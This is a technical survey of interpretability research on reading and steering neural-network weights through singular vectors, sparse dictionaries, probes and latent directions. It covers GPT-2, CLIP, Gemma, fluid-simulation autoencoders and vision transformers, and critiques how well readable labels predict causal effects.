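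Attention heads move information between tokens, much as self-attention moves it between positions in a diffusion model's picture. Each head takes a weighted average x of the vectors of the tokens so far and adds Wx to the residual stream of the current token. W, the head's value-output matrix, is the product of a value matrix, which shrinks x to 64 numbers in GPT-2, and an output matrix, which expands them again. W therefore has at most 64 channels with a nonzero gain. In each channel, v describes what the head picks up from other tokens, and u describes what it adds in response.

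Every layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. It multiplies the residual vector by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by an output matrix.

No nonlinearity separates the value matrix from the output matrix, so the singular vectors of either matrix alone would be arbitrary, but those of their product are not. A normalisation step before each head also multiplies each entry by a learned scale, and *From Weights to Concepts* folds these scales into the neighbouring matrices before the decomposition.

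### A word list is a prediction

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the residual vector r into one score per token. Ignoring a final normalisation, adding a step αu just before this point gives

W_U(r + αu) = W_Ur + αW_Uu.

Each entry of W_Uu is therefore the amount by which one token's score rises per unit of α. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, and their rows in W_U are (1, 0) for "fire", (−0.9, 0.2) for "ice" and (0, 1) for "the". For u = (1, 0), W_Uu is (1, −0.9, 0). A step of α = 2 raises the score of "fire" by 2, lowers that of "ice" by 1.8 and leaves that of "the" unchanged. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the probability of "fire" relative to "the" is multiplied by e², or about 7.4.

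The two ends of a direction can have different labels, here "fire" and "ice", so a careful user reads both.

The formula is exact only for a vector added at the end of the network. An early-layer head adds its u to a residual stream that many later layers process, and those layers may cancel or change its effect. For such a head, the word list is a guess about the effect.

### Themes in GPT-2

In 2022, researchers ran an early test of reading singular vectors as word lists on several sizes of GPT-2, concentrating on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. They decomposed the heads' value-output matrices and both MLP matrices, then multiplied the singular vectors on the residual-stream side by the unembedding matrix.

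Many of the lists had obvious themes. In one head of layer 22, the second direction gave words about writing, the third and fourth gave words about recordings, the fifth and sixth gave words about newspapers and reading, and the seventh gave words about social media. The first direction usually gave only very common or very rare tokens. Another head in that layer had fire and ice at opposite ends of the same direction. A third head gave mostly punctuation patterns and lists with no apparent theme. The matrices that determine which tokens a head attends to gave much poorer results, perhaps because attention depends more on position and grammar than on meaning.

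The researchers judged about 70 to 80 per cent of the top 50 directions in the later layers to be highly interpretable. For a fuller count, they checked 40 directions in each of the 24 MLP input matrices by hand, accepting a direction if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens fitted one theme and rejecting mixtures of themes. The 960 judgements took about six hours, or 22 seconds each. Readable directions were more common in deeper layers, and most directions up to about layer 5 had no clear theme.

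They then automated the task by prompting GPT-3 to propose a theme for each of the first 30 directions in the MLP matrices of three GPT-2 models, and used a second prompt to check each answer. The share of directions judged readable rose from about 40–50 per cent in the early layers to 80–90 per cent in the later ones. People had found the first direction unreadable, the middle ones clearest and the last ones poor, but GPT-3 judged about the same share readable at every rank. GPT-3 also tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and the researchers had no correct answers to check either set of judgements against.

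Matrices of random numbers produced no themes, so the lists reflect something the model learned. But readers of the work pointed out that decomposing a simple table of how often each word occurs in each document also gives readable dimensions. A coherent list may therefore show only that the weights encode which words tend to occur together.

The researchers tested the second claim on a small scale. They removed a channel by replacing W with W − σuvᵀ, and gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". As expected from the labels, removing the "fire" channel lowered the probability of "fire" much more than removing other channels did, and removing an "ice" channel raised it. However, removing one channel rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because many layers do similar work.

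### One label for a whole head

The random matrices do not settle whether each direction is meaningful on its own. The directions in one head often belonged to one broad subject, such as reading and writing, so a random mixture of them might also have produced a coherent list of words. In that case, the space they span would be meaningful, but the individual directions might not be. Nearly equal singular values would make the individual directions arbitrary, as one reader objected, but the researchers replied that the gaps between the values in their data were wide enough and that a misleading plot had hidden them.

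Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, avoid choosing axes. They take the unembedding vector e of each token, subtract the average over all tokens, scale the result to length 1 and compute

‖Pe‖,

where P projects onto the 64-dimensional space spanned by one of the head's weight matrices. The tokens with the longest projections become the label for that matrix. Rotating the axes within the space does not change P, so it cannot change the label. In GPT-2 Small, a random vector of length 1 would have a projection of about √(64/768) = 0.29, which gives a baseline for judging the scores.

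The drawback is a coarser name. Separate themes for "newspapers" and "social media" merge into one list, as do opposite ends such as "fire" and "ice". The list also omits the gains.

Yamagiwa and colleagues recovered known connections between heads even though they ignored the gains. They used a standard puzzle in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that some heads suppress the repeated name and later heads copy the remaining one. The space that one suppressing head writes to overlapped strongly with the spaces that determine where several copying heads attend. An older measure that weights each direction by its singular value showed the known connections less clearly.

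### More features than perpendicular directions

A 768-dimensional space can have at most 768 perpendicular directions, and the SVD of one GPT-2 head can return only 64. A language model probably distinguishes far more features than that. The 2022 researchers accepted this objection but suggested that singular vectors might still capture a good portion of the important features, or useful averages of similar ones.

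A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if few of them occur at once, which is called superposition. The fire and ice direction is the simplest case, with two features in one dimension. Positive values mean fire and negative values mean ice, so the value is ambiguous only when a text involves both.

Three features can share a plane in the same way if their directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ are 120 degrees apart. When only f₁ is present, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero leaves the correct answer. In higher dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are typically within about two degrees of perpendicular, so thousands of features can fit with slight interference between most pairs.

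The SVD cannot recover the three directions in the plane. A matrix with f₁, f₂ and f₃ as its columns satisfies

WWᵀ = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ = 1.5I,

so both its gains are 1.22 and any two perpendicular output directions will do. Even if one of them happens to be f₁, the other lies halfway between f₂ and −f₃, at 30 degrees from each. Its word list would look good, with the words for f₂ at one end and those for f₃ at the other. But no step along it could strengthen f₂ without weakening f₃, although the network can represent the two separately.

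Sparse dictionaries drop the requirement that directions be perpendicular. The usual version is a sparse autoencoder, which records a model's internal vectors x on a large body of text and learns a matrix D with many more columns than x has entries. It minimises

‖x − Da‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …),

where the second term favours explanations in which most of the coefficients a are zero. In the plane, describing f₂ with its own column costs one unit of this penalty. Describing it with f₁ and the perpendicular axis costs 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37. The penalty therefore favours the three true directions over a perpendicular pair. Researchers usually name each column after the texts that activate it most.

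Unlike the SVD, this method needs data and training, and the result depends on both. *From Weights to Concepts* cites earlier findings that training on similar data sets can produce entirely different dictionaries, and that a column for a broad concept may stay inactive in some cases because a column for a narrower concept activates instead. A sparse dictionary describes the vectors that pass through a model, while singular vectors describe what a particular matrix does to those vectors.

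### Red, winter and pairs in CLIP

When an image network has no vocabulary, researchers have to label its singular vectors another way. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) uses pictures, including artificial images optimised to activate a singular direction strongly. Labelling is more direct with CLIP, which maps images and captions into one shared space, so researchers can compare a singular vector with the vectors for thousands of phrases.

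*From Weights to Concepts* applies this to the value-output matrices in the last four layers of a CLIP image network. Each layer has 16 heads with 64 channels each, so the four layers have 4,096 channels. The paper's main analysis labels the output directions (the matrices' right singular vectors) because these contribute directly to the final description of the image.

Taking the closest phrases can give an incomplete name. If a direction means "red apple" but the available phrases include only "red" and "apple", the top matches may all concern one of the two. The paper therefore describes each direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases with positive weights, which is itself a small sparse dictionary problem. It begins with the closest phrase, subtracts what that phrase explains, and looks for another phrase c that maximises

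r·c + λ × (average similarity of c to the phrases already chosen),

where r is the part still unexplained. After each choice it recalculates the weights, and it stops at a fixed number, such as five.

One direction in the last layer yielded five phrases about red, including "pink red" and "red telephone". One in the layer before it yielded a set of winter scenes. Another yielded pairs of things, including "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". A fourth mixed "ocean beach" and "surf culture" with places in southern California, a combination that might well come from captioned photographs.

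The similarity term makes the labels easier to read, but it can also hide entanglement. If a direction mixes winter with the colour red, the term favours adding a second winter phrase before a red one. A language model rated the labels for coherence, and part of that rating must reflect the term's bias towards similar phrases. The paper also measured how well each weighted sum reproduced its singular vector. Choosing only the closest phrases gave coherent labels but poor reproductions, while removing the similarity term gave better reproductions but less coherent labels. Even 50 phrases did not fully reproduce every vector, but replacing the last layer's singular vectors with their reproductions hardly reduced classification accuracy.

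The paper also tests the second claim. A language model used the labels to pick out the channels relevant to a task. For Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, the edit set the singular values of all background-related channels to zero. For three other classification tasks, the edit multiplied each singular value by a factor that depended on how closely the channel's label matched the class names. The control made the same kind of edit to randomly chosen channels or by random amounts.

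| Accuracy (%) | Unedited | Random edit | Edit guided by labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, overall | 73.5 | 72.0 | 82.7 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 47.9 | 45.1 | 70.6 |
| Flowers | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| Aircraft | 36.6 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| Textures | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 |

The Waterbirds result is strong evidence that the "background" labels, as a group, predict what their channels do. Removing the labelled channels raised accuracy by 9 points overall and by 23 in the worst group, while removing the same number of random channels lowered it slightly. An earlier method that labels and removes entire heads reached 81.8 per cent overall and 68.0 per cent in the worst group, so removing whole heads already gave most of the benefit. A stricter control would remove channels with similar gains but unrelated labels. The improvements on the other three tasks were one point or less.

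An attempt to suppress violent and sexual content worked less well. The test measured how often the edited model returned the matching safe item for an unsafe query. This rate rose from 29.3 to 29.5 per cent for text queries and from 38.9 to 40.4 per cent for image queries. A version of CLIP trained for this purpose reached 46.3 and 62.3 per cent. The readable labels for unsafe concepts evidently did not identify enough of the parts of the model that handle those concepts.

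The paper also decomposed the change in the weights after further training on flowers, pets or birds. The singular vectors of the original matrices hardly changed, but most singular vectors of the weight change had labels that fitted the new subject, such as "alpine flowers" or "english bulldog". Hartl and colleagues also found interpretable directions in weight changes in their emoji experiments. The paper's result is evidence only that the directions have readable labels, because the paper does not describe removing them to see whether the new skill disappears.

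### "He" and "she" in GPT-2 Small

A direction can have a readable label but play no part in the task the label suggests. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) found a clear example in *Beyond Components* by measuring which channels GPT-2 Small needs for particular tasks.

They decomposed four kinds of matrix: the value-output matrices, the query-key matrices that decide which tokens a head attends to, and the MLP input and output matrices. Each includes its offsets, which adds one channel to the 64 of a value-output matrix. Each channel then gets an adjustable number m between 0 and 1. For the value-output and MLP matrices, the channel receives

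mx + (1 − m)x′,

where x is the signal from the real prompt and x′ the signal from an altered prompt with a different answer. Training adjusts only these numbers, keeping the model's predictions close to the original while pushing as many of the numbers as possible towards zero.

On the puzzle about Mary and John, the model kept 9 per cent of its channels and its accuracy fell from 79 to 70 per cent. On a task that asks for "he" or "she", it kept 3 per cent and accuracy fell from 77 to 75 per cent. On a third task, which is to continue a phrase such as "from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year, it kept 5 per cent, but the exact-match score was only 0.33. A changed answer can still be correct, since several years would fit, but this result hardly supports the paper's description of the effect as minimal. The selected channels reproduced the original behaviour better than the same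 number of channels with the largest singular values, so a channel's gain was a poor guide to whether a task depends on it.

Ahmad and colleagues named some channels by looking at which tokens activated them. In one name-copying head, a channel gave people's names an average score of +3.52 and verbs −4.44, which fits the label "entities versus actions". In another head, a channel they describe as favouring the correct name did so in only 54 to 59 per cent of cases, when chance would be 50 per cent. They acknowledge that their masks do not show what each direction causes.

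The pronoun task provides a proper test, with prompts such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he". Ahmad and colleagues projected the output directions onto the vocabulary and compared how strongly each channel responded to prompts about men and women.

| Location | Top words | Gain | Response to "he" prompts | Response to "she" prompts | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
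| Layer 9, head 7 | His, his, He | 8.87 | +0.115 | −0.453 | 1.00 |
| Layer 10, head 9 | her, she, She | 9.15 | −0.273 | +0.652 | 1.00 |
| Layer 11, head 7 | herself, Her, her | 22.07 | +0.755 | +0.774 | 0.00001 |

The channel in layer 11 has the largest gain and an obviously feminine label, but it responds almost equally to prompts about men and women. Its contribution (gain times response) changes only from 16.7 to 17.1 between the two kinds of prompt, while the layer 10 channel's contribution changes from −2.5 to 6.0. Someone who relied on the gain and the word list would therefore have picked the wrong channel.

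The near-zero m shows that the layer 11 channel does not help the model choose between the pronouns, but the channel could still have an effect. Setting m to zero replaces the channel's signal with the signal from another prompt, and for this channel the two are nearly the same. Removing the channel altogether might still make "she" less likely in every sentence.

To test whether the discriminating channels control the choice of pronoun, Ahmad and colleagues replaced each channel's response with its average for the opposite gender and multiplied the change by a factor. They added the sum of these scaled changes to the residual stream just before the unembedding. In the next table, the margin is the score of the correct pronoun minus that of the opposite one, and the percentages are the shares of correct predictions that flipped.

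| Factor | "He" prompts | "She" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | +2.53 | +2.84 |
| 1 | −1.10, 83.5% flipped | +1.01, 4.7% flipped |
| 2 | −3.82, 100% | −1.73, 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80, 100% | −9.87, 100% |
| 20 | −42.31, 100% | −40.82, 100% |

The first swap, with a factor of 1, is the most informative because it uses responses that the model actually produces. Swapping these channels was enough to reverse most "he" predictions. For "she", the swap removed about two thirds of the margin but reversed few predictions, so other parts of the model must also support that choice.

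Results with the larger factors are less informative, because a vector added just before the unembedding changes the word scores almost exactly as its word list indicates. A large enough multiple of a vector labelled "she" is therefore bound to produce "she". The paper's claim that the swaps flip predictions with perfect accuracy depends on this amplification. Adding the same vectors in the layers that contain their heads would have been a harder test, since the later layers could have compensated for the change.

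### How far the label survives the later layers

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, measured directly how well word lists predict the effect of a push at different depths. They used Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with 26 layers, and claimed no readable names for its directions. (They credit Xue and Andrzejak, at the ICML conference in 2026, with treating each channel as a detector joined to an effector.)

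For the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, they added 2u after the layer's normalisation and recorded how every token's score changed. They then used rank correlation to compare the order of these changes with the order in the word list W_Uu. A correlation of 1 means the two orders agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Layers | MLP output | Attention output |
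|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The word lists predicted the effect well in the last layer, moderately in most of the others and hardly at all for the earliest MLPs. This matches the GPT-2 finding that readable lists become more common with depth. The early directions may have meanings that later layers respond to, but the unembedding is poorly suited to reading them. The trend with depth may also explain why the CLIP labels, which all come from the last four layers, worked as well as they did on Waterbirds.

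Manvi and Tajreen report that all 182 matrices they tested passed their checks, but the checks were lenient. A rank correlation of 0.05 was enough, as was an overlap of two words among the top 20. They did not apply the requirement to the first six layers or to matrices that don't write to the residual stream. The software also tried several settings and kept the best one that passed.

Their main proposal is to cut each matrix into blocks of columns, usually 512 wide, and take the top two channels of each block. They do this because different groups of inputs may have their own output directions, which a single SVD would blend. They scored each direction by the share of the layer's output that lies along it, minus the share along a random direction. In the attention output of layer 18, the block directions averaged 0.383, compared with 0.102 for directions from the whole matrix. In the MLP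 output of layer 12, the averages were 0.122 and 0.015.

This comparison favours the blocks for a reason unrelated to meaning. The output directions of the whole matrix are perpendicular, so their shares add up to at most 1, and eight of them can average at most 0.125. Directions from different blocks can nearly coincide, so the same part of the output can be counted several times. At the default block width, the attention output has four blocks and eight directions, so an average share of 0.383 would mean a total of about 3. The high score therefore suggests that several blocks have nearly the same output direction. It does not show that splitting the matrix into blocks separated features that were blended in the whole matrix.

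Two other matrices failed the original tests because the model never uses them alone. In Gemma's MLP, for example, a second signal called a gate multiplies each output of one input matrix. Manvi and Tajreen multiplied the rows of that matrix by their average gate values before decomposing it. Averaging an image generator's Jacobian similarly accounts for what happens after the first layer.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) decomposes a Jacobian of the whole model, which takes all the later layers into account. It holds the input-dependent parts of the calculation fixed, so for one prompt the model becomes a single linear map from input vectors to the output vector. In models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a few singular vectors were enough to approximate this map. The input directions matched words in the prompt, and the output directions matched the model's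 likely next words, of which "most" was the strongest. Each label applies only to one prompt, just as an image generator's local directions apply only to one latent code.

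## Fluid simulations: directions that predict a property without changing it

A direction in a language model can have a readable word list and still have no effect on whether the model outputs "he" or "she". The gap between readability and effect is easier to measure in a simulated fluid, because a flow's energy and the scale of its swirls can be calculated exactly, without an attribute predictor. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, trained several kinds of network on simulated flows and compared what their latent codes predict with what changes when the codes are altered.

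### Loudness and spectral shape

The simulations follow an unstirred two-dimensional fluid on a square grid of 64 × 64 points. Each point has a velocity and a vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid spins there. The energy E is half the average squared velocity, and the enstrophy Z is half the average squared vorticity. Modgil's steering tests use two numbers,

a = log E and s = log(Z/E),

called loudness and spectral shape. Doubling every velocity multiplies both E and Z by four, so a rises and s stays the same. Spectral shape rises when energy moves into smaller swirls, because a pattern with k waves across the square has Z = k²E. If half the energy is in a pattern with k = 2 and half in one with k = 4, then Z/E = 10 and s = 2.30. Moving another quarter of the energy into the finer pattern raises s to 2.56.

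A small convolutional encoder turns each flow into an 8 × 8 grid of features, and averaging them over the grid gives a latent code of 128 numbers. In most of the networks, a decoder then renders the flow as a picture. Some of these networks are plain autoencoders. Others add VICReg, a penalty that keeps the latent numbers varied and uncorrelated, or render a later moment instead of the present one.

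Modgil separates three properties that are easy to confuse. A quantity is decodable if a linear probe (a weighted sum of the latent numbers, fitted with labels) predicts it. It is prominent if one of the code's main directions, found without labels, tracks it. It is steerable if moving the code along a direction changes that quantity in the decoded flow without breaking anything else.

### Prediction without physics

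Modgil ran three pre-registered studies, fixing the hypotheses and pass marks before opening the test data once. The first tested a network that predicts the latent code of a later moment without generating an image. A probe on its codes explained 93 per cent of the variance in enstrophy. This is weak evidence that the network had learned fluid physics, because the same probe reached 73 per cent on an untrained network, 96 per cent on a network trained on made-up dynamics, and 97 per cent on one that was never shown the flow moving. The network failed all three criteria, and the verdict was "not supported".

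In the second study, plain autoencoders did make enstrophy prominent. The correlation between enstrophy and their best unlabelled direction was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network. Adding VICReg lowered this correlation, even though it made enstrophy easier for a probe to predict. VICReg also made the rendered flows about 25 times less accurate, which may account for part of that drop.

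An exploratory test had already suggested that a direction can be prominent without controlling the property it predicts. Modgil pushed a network two standard deviations along its enstrophy direction, and the enstrophy of the rendered flow changed by only 1 to 5 per cent. In two of three training runs, this change was within the range produced by random directions.

### Eighty-four weak directions

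The third study began with a search for "dials", directions along which a user could move to change one property of the flow. Modgil tested the first four principal components of the latent codes in each of 21 networks, for 84 candidates in total. He moved codes up to two standard deviations either way along each candidate and measured a and s in the rendered vorticity field. A candidate's effect was the sum of the absolute changes in a and s for a step of one standard deviation.

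The threshold was an effect of 0.1, which in the example with two patterns would mean moving about 9 per cent of the energy from the coarse pattern to the fine one. None of the 84 directions reached it, and the largest effect was 0.086. If that effect were entirely a change in loudness, it would raise the energy by 9 per cent, or the velocities by about 4 per cent. Modgil later doubled the threshold to 0.2.

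A direction fitted with labels predicted spectral shape almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but moving codes along it barely changed the rendered field. An untrained encoder predicted spectral shape nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.96, so training added little to the prediction. This is probably because random filters respond differently to fine and coarse patterns, so their averages carry information about spectral shape whether or not a decoder uses it.

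These results come from the study's exploratory stage, not its sealed test, and all 21 networks share one small encoder design and one simulator. The results show that a direction can predict a property almost perfectly without controlling it, but they don't show how often this happens in other networks.

### Why a good predictor may control nothing

Prediction depends on where the codes of real flows lie, while control depends on how the decoder responds when a code moves. Suppose a code stores a bar's log-size ℓ twice, as z₁ = ℓ and z₂ = ℓ, and the decoder reads only the first copy:

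log-size = 1·z₁ + 0·z₂.

A probe that reads z₂ predicts the log-size perfectly, but moving the code along (0, 1) doesn't change the decoder's output, because that direction is a right singular vector with a gain of zero. The data don't reveal this, since z₁, z₂ and their average all predict the log-size equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls it underspecification when several explanations fit the observations equally well.

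A predictor can also point the wrong way because it uses one number to cancel an irrelevant part of another. Let z₁ = ℓ + d and z₂ = d, where ℓ is the bar's length and d is its brightness, which is unrelated to length. The best predictor of ℓ is z₁ − z₂, which gives z₂ a large weight even though z₂ contains no information about length. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes the same effect in brain scans, where an uninformative location can get a large weight because it cancels noise that it shares with informative ones.

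Making the bar longer moves its code along (1, 0), but the predictor of its log-size points along (1, −1). *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) calls the first kind of direction the signal and the second the filter. The filter here predicts log-size perfectly, but if the decoder recovers both features correctly, adding (1, −1) to the code raises the log-size by 2 and also lowers the brightness by 1.

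The gap between predicting a property and changing it also appears in language models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) lists cases from several fields, including tool-using agents that failed to act on information that a probe could decode almost perfectly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the reverse, directions that made a model perform a task although the model's unembedding matrix could not decode the task from its internal signals.

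### Why a singular vector fails differently

Modgil's 84 candidates were principal components of latent codes, and the spectral-shape direction was fitted to labels. None of these directions was a singular vector of a decoder's weights, so their failure doesn't show that SeFa fails. A step along a principal component of the codes may have no effect on the decoder's output, but a step along the top right-singular vector always changes the next layer's values, even if later layers remove the change.

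The more likely failure of a singular vector is to change the output a great deal without matching any one property. Modgil's tests would catch this through a score called selectivity,

|Δs| / (|Δa| + |Δs|),

which is near 0 for a direction that changes only loudness and near 1 for one that changes only spectral shape. A loudness dial must score at most 0.2 and a shape dial at least 0.7. If log-size and angle replace loudness and shape, both singular vectors of the bar decoder W = [[3, 1], [1, 3]] score exactly 0.5. They would pass any reasonable test of effect and fail the test of selectivity.

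Later in the project, Modgil tried an SVD of the response of the output's spectrum to the latent numbers. The method failed because it picked directions along which real codes barely vary. SeFa has the same weakness, as the comparison with GANSpace showed. Decomposing JC^(1/2), where J is the Jacobian and C is the covariance of the codes, would account for both how strongly the output responds to a direction and how much the codes vary along it. But it would require a sample of codes, which decomposing the weights alone does not.

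### Giving each property one route

If the decoder doesn't use a direction because it gets the same information elsewhere, removing the other source should make the direction affect the output. Modgil built a network on this principle. One encoder produces a "dial code" of eight numbers, which adjusts the strength of the features at every stage of the decoder. A second encoder supplies the content, such as where the swirls are, but it receives only flows rescaled to a standard amplitude, so the decoder can get the original amplitude only from the dial code. Modgil also randomly distorted the balance of coarse and fine patterns in the content encoder's input to make it a weaker source of information about spectral shape.

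The exploratory runs fit the two-copy explanation. Without the distortion, a probe could predict spectral shape from the content encoder's input with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.97, and the candidate shape dial had a selectivity of only 0.07. With mild distortion, R² fell to 0.61 and selectivity rose to 0.88. The decoder's design also changed between these two runs, but the final test used the same design for both versions.

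The next problem was finding the dials within the eight-number code. Principal components did not separate them, because loudness and spectral shape have a correlation of −0.82 in these flows and the main directions mix the two. Modgil instead looked for the direction whose effect is most like multiplying the whole picture by a number c. If y₀ is the original picture and y_α the picture after a step, the rule minimises

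Σ‖y_α − cy₀‖² / Σ‖y_α − y₀‖².

Without the denominator, a direction that changes nothing would score best. In one exploratory version, the chosen direction left less than 4 per cent of the change unexplained, compared with 31 to 59 per cent for the first principal component.

For spectral shape, Modgil first searched among directions perpendicular to the loudness dial, but every run produced an even mixture of loudness and shape. Modgil then searched among directions perpendicular to the gradient of loudness, the direction in the code along which loudness rises fastest.

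The bar decoder shows why the second rule is better. The direction that changes size alone is (3, −1)/√10. A unit step along the perpendicular direction, (1, 3)/√10, changes both properties, adding 1.90 to the log-size and 3.16 to the angle. Log-size is 3z₁ + z₂, so its gradient is (3, 1). The direction perpendicular to this gradient, (−1, 3)/√10, changes the angle alone. It is one of the two clean directions that the SVD could not return, and finding it requires a way to measure size but no label for angle.

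For the final test, Modgil trained five new networks and two kinds of control, then applied the fixed rules to two sealed sets of flows. To pass, a direction had to have an effect of at least 0.2 and the right selectivity, change its property steadily, and produce realistic flows. Encoding the altered flow again also had to recover the shift along that direction.

| Network | Valid loudness dial | Valid shape dial |
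|---|---|---|
| Full design | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| No distortion of the content | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Untrained | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The test required both dials to work in at least four of the five main networks. They did in three, so the verdict was "partially supported". The successful dials worked well, with effects of 0.57 to 0.65 for loudness and 0.33 to 0.46 for shape. The controls support the idea that a decoder uses a direction when it has no better source for the same information. But with only five networks, the true success rate for both dials could be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. The design also made the rendered flows less accurate, with about 2.2 times the error of an autoencoder trained with VICReg.

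### Where a depth probe reads

A probe has a weight matrix too, and its singular vectors show which directions it uses to make its predictions. In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) used the internal features of three fixed image networks, DINOv2, MAE and iBOT, to train probes that estimate the distance to each part of a room. DINOv2 learns by matching its outputs for different views of a picture, MAE by filling in hidden patches, and iBOT by doing both.

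The linear probe takes features from four layers at once and sorts each patch into one of 256 depth ranges. Zhou and colleagues computed its SVD, W = UΣVᵀ, kept only the part of the features z that lies along the first k right singular vectors, and passed it through the same probe. If V_k holds those vectors, the result is

WV_kV_kᵀz = σ₁u₁(v₁·z) + … + σ_k u_k(v_k·z),

so the intervention keeps the k strongest channels of the probe and removes the rest. They compared this with keeping k random directions and with keeping everything except the top k.

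The next table gives the share of predicted depths within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The second probe adds a nonlinear step for each patch, and the third also combines information from different patches.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear, one patch | Nonlinear, many patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| iBOT | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.852 |
| MAE | 0.603 | 0.639 | 0.702 |

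A linear probe could read most of the available depth information from DINOv2, while combining patches helped more with MAE. For MAE, 32 singular directions were enough to recover over 98 per cent of the linear probe's accuracy, although that accuracy was low. DINOv2 needed at least 64 directions. Both controls scored below 0.18.

These results show that the probe reads depth from a small part of the feature space, but the rest could also contain depth information that the probe never learned to read. In the example with two copies of log-size, removing z₂ would make a probe that reads z₂ fail, even though z₁ still holds a perfect copy. Training a new probe on the remaining features would test for such copies. The random control is also easy to beat, since 32 random directions out of 4,096 keep on average less than 1 per cent of a vector's squared length.

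To find which layers hold the geometry, Zhou and colleagues divided each right singular vector into four blocks, one per layer, and added up σ²‖v‖² for each block. In DINOv2, the middle two of the four layers accounted for 72.5 per cent of the total and the last for 10.3 per cent. Each layer's sum equals the sum of the squared weights attached to that layer, so it can be computed without an SVD. It also depends on the scale of the features, since halving one layer's features would double the weights they need and quadruple that layer's sum.

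Separate probes for each of DINOv2's 24 layers give better evidence. They were most accurate at layer 18 for surface orientation, layer 21 for depth and layer 24 for naming objects, so geometry is easiest to read somewhat before the final layer. It is still unclear whether DINOv2 itself uses these directions, because the intervention changed only the probe's input and nothing inside the network.

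### What a fixed test adds to pictures

In a much larger fluid model, pushing along a single direction did change the flow. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, Bietti and colleagues (2025) studied Walrus, a network trained on many kinds of physical simulation. They found a direction by averaging its internal signals over flows with vortices and subtracting the average over smooth flows. Adding this direction to the signals of new simulations created vortices in smooth flows, and subtracting it removed existing ones.

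This does not contradict Modgil's result, because Fear and colleagues intervened just before the decoder, in a different network, and a difference of averages follows the signal instead of the filter. In the brightness example, the difference between the average codes of long and short bars points along (1, 0) if the two groups are equally bright.

But Fear and colleagues' evidence is a set of pictures, which can mislead. Walrus predicts how a flow changes from one step to the next. If a push only switched off those changes, a flow that started smooth would stay smooth, and the push would seem to have suppressed a vortex. For this reason, the researchers also tested whether the direction could create vortices. In one version of the experiment, the negative push inverted the pressure pattern instead of flattening it. Someone looking only at the dye in the fluid would have missed this. Fear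 and colleagues set no minimum effect in advance and leave open whether the altered flows are physically plausible.

A fixed threshold lets failures be counted, so "barely changed" can be reported as 0 of 84. But it catches only the problems it measures. Some of Modgil's early dials passed tests based on the median flow even though the strongest pushes turned 5 to 14 per cent of flows into checkerboards. Modgil then added a limit on such artefacts and withdrew the earlier successes.

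Pre-registration prevents researchers from choosing the threshold, or the property to measure, after seeing which choice looks best. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100 per cent accurate, because few posts do. A model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35 per cent of the variance. A researcher who had tried both could report only the first. Someone who inspects 50 traversals before deciding what to call them has at least as much freedom to pick a favourable result.

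Modgil's second study shows how the commitment can make a hypothesis fail. The hypothesis required VICReg to reduce the prominence of enstrophy by at least 0.20. The networks from the exploratory stage would have passed with a reduction of 0.26, but the plan called for newly trained networks. For one of the two types of autoencoder, these reached only 0.15, so the hypothesis failed. In the third study, a second rule for finding the shape dial also succeeded in three of five networks, but not the same three. Choosing the better rule for each network afterwards would have given five successes out of five.

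An untrained baseline tests whether a result depends on anything the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a study in which a standard brain scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper repeats the exercise with a language model that has random weights. Some of the model's principal components correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative, and a probe predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of correlations tested would remove the first result, but harder cases need a comparison with a random network.

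An untrained generator is a less useful baseline for a traversal because it produces only noise, which nobody would call "size" or "angle". The paper also suggests random rotations of a network's internal signals as a baseline. For singular vectors, this means comparing the leading directions with random mixtures of them, which the flow-matching experiment did not do. The people naming the results should not know which set they are looking at.
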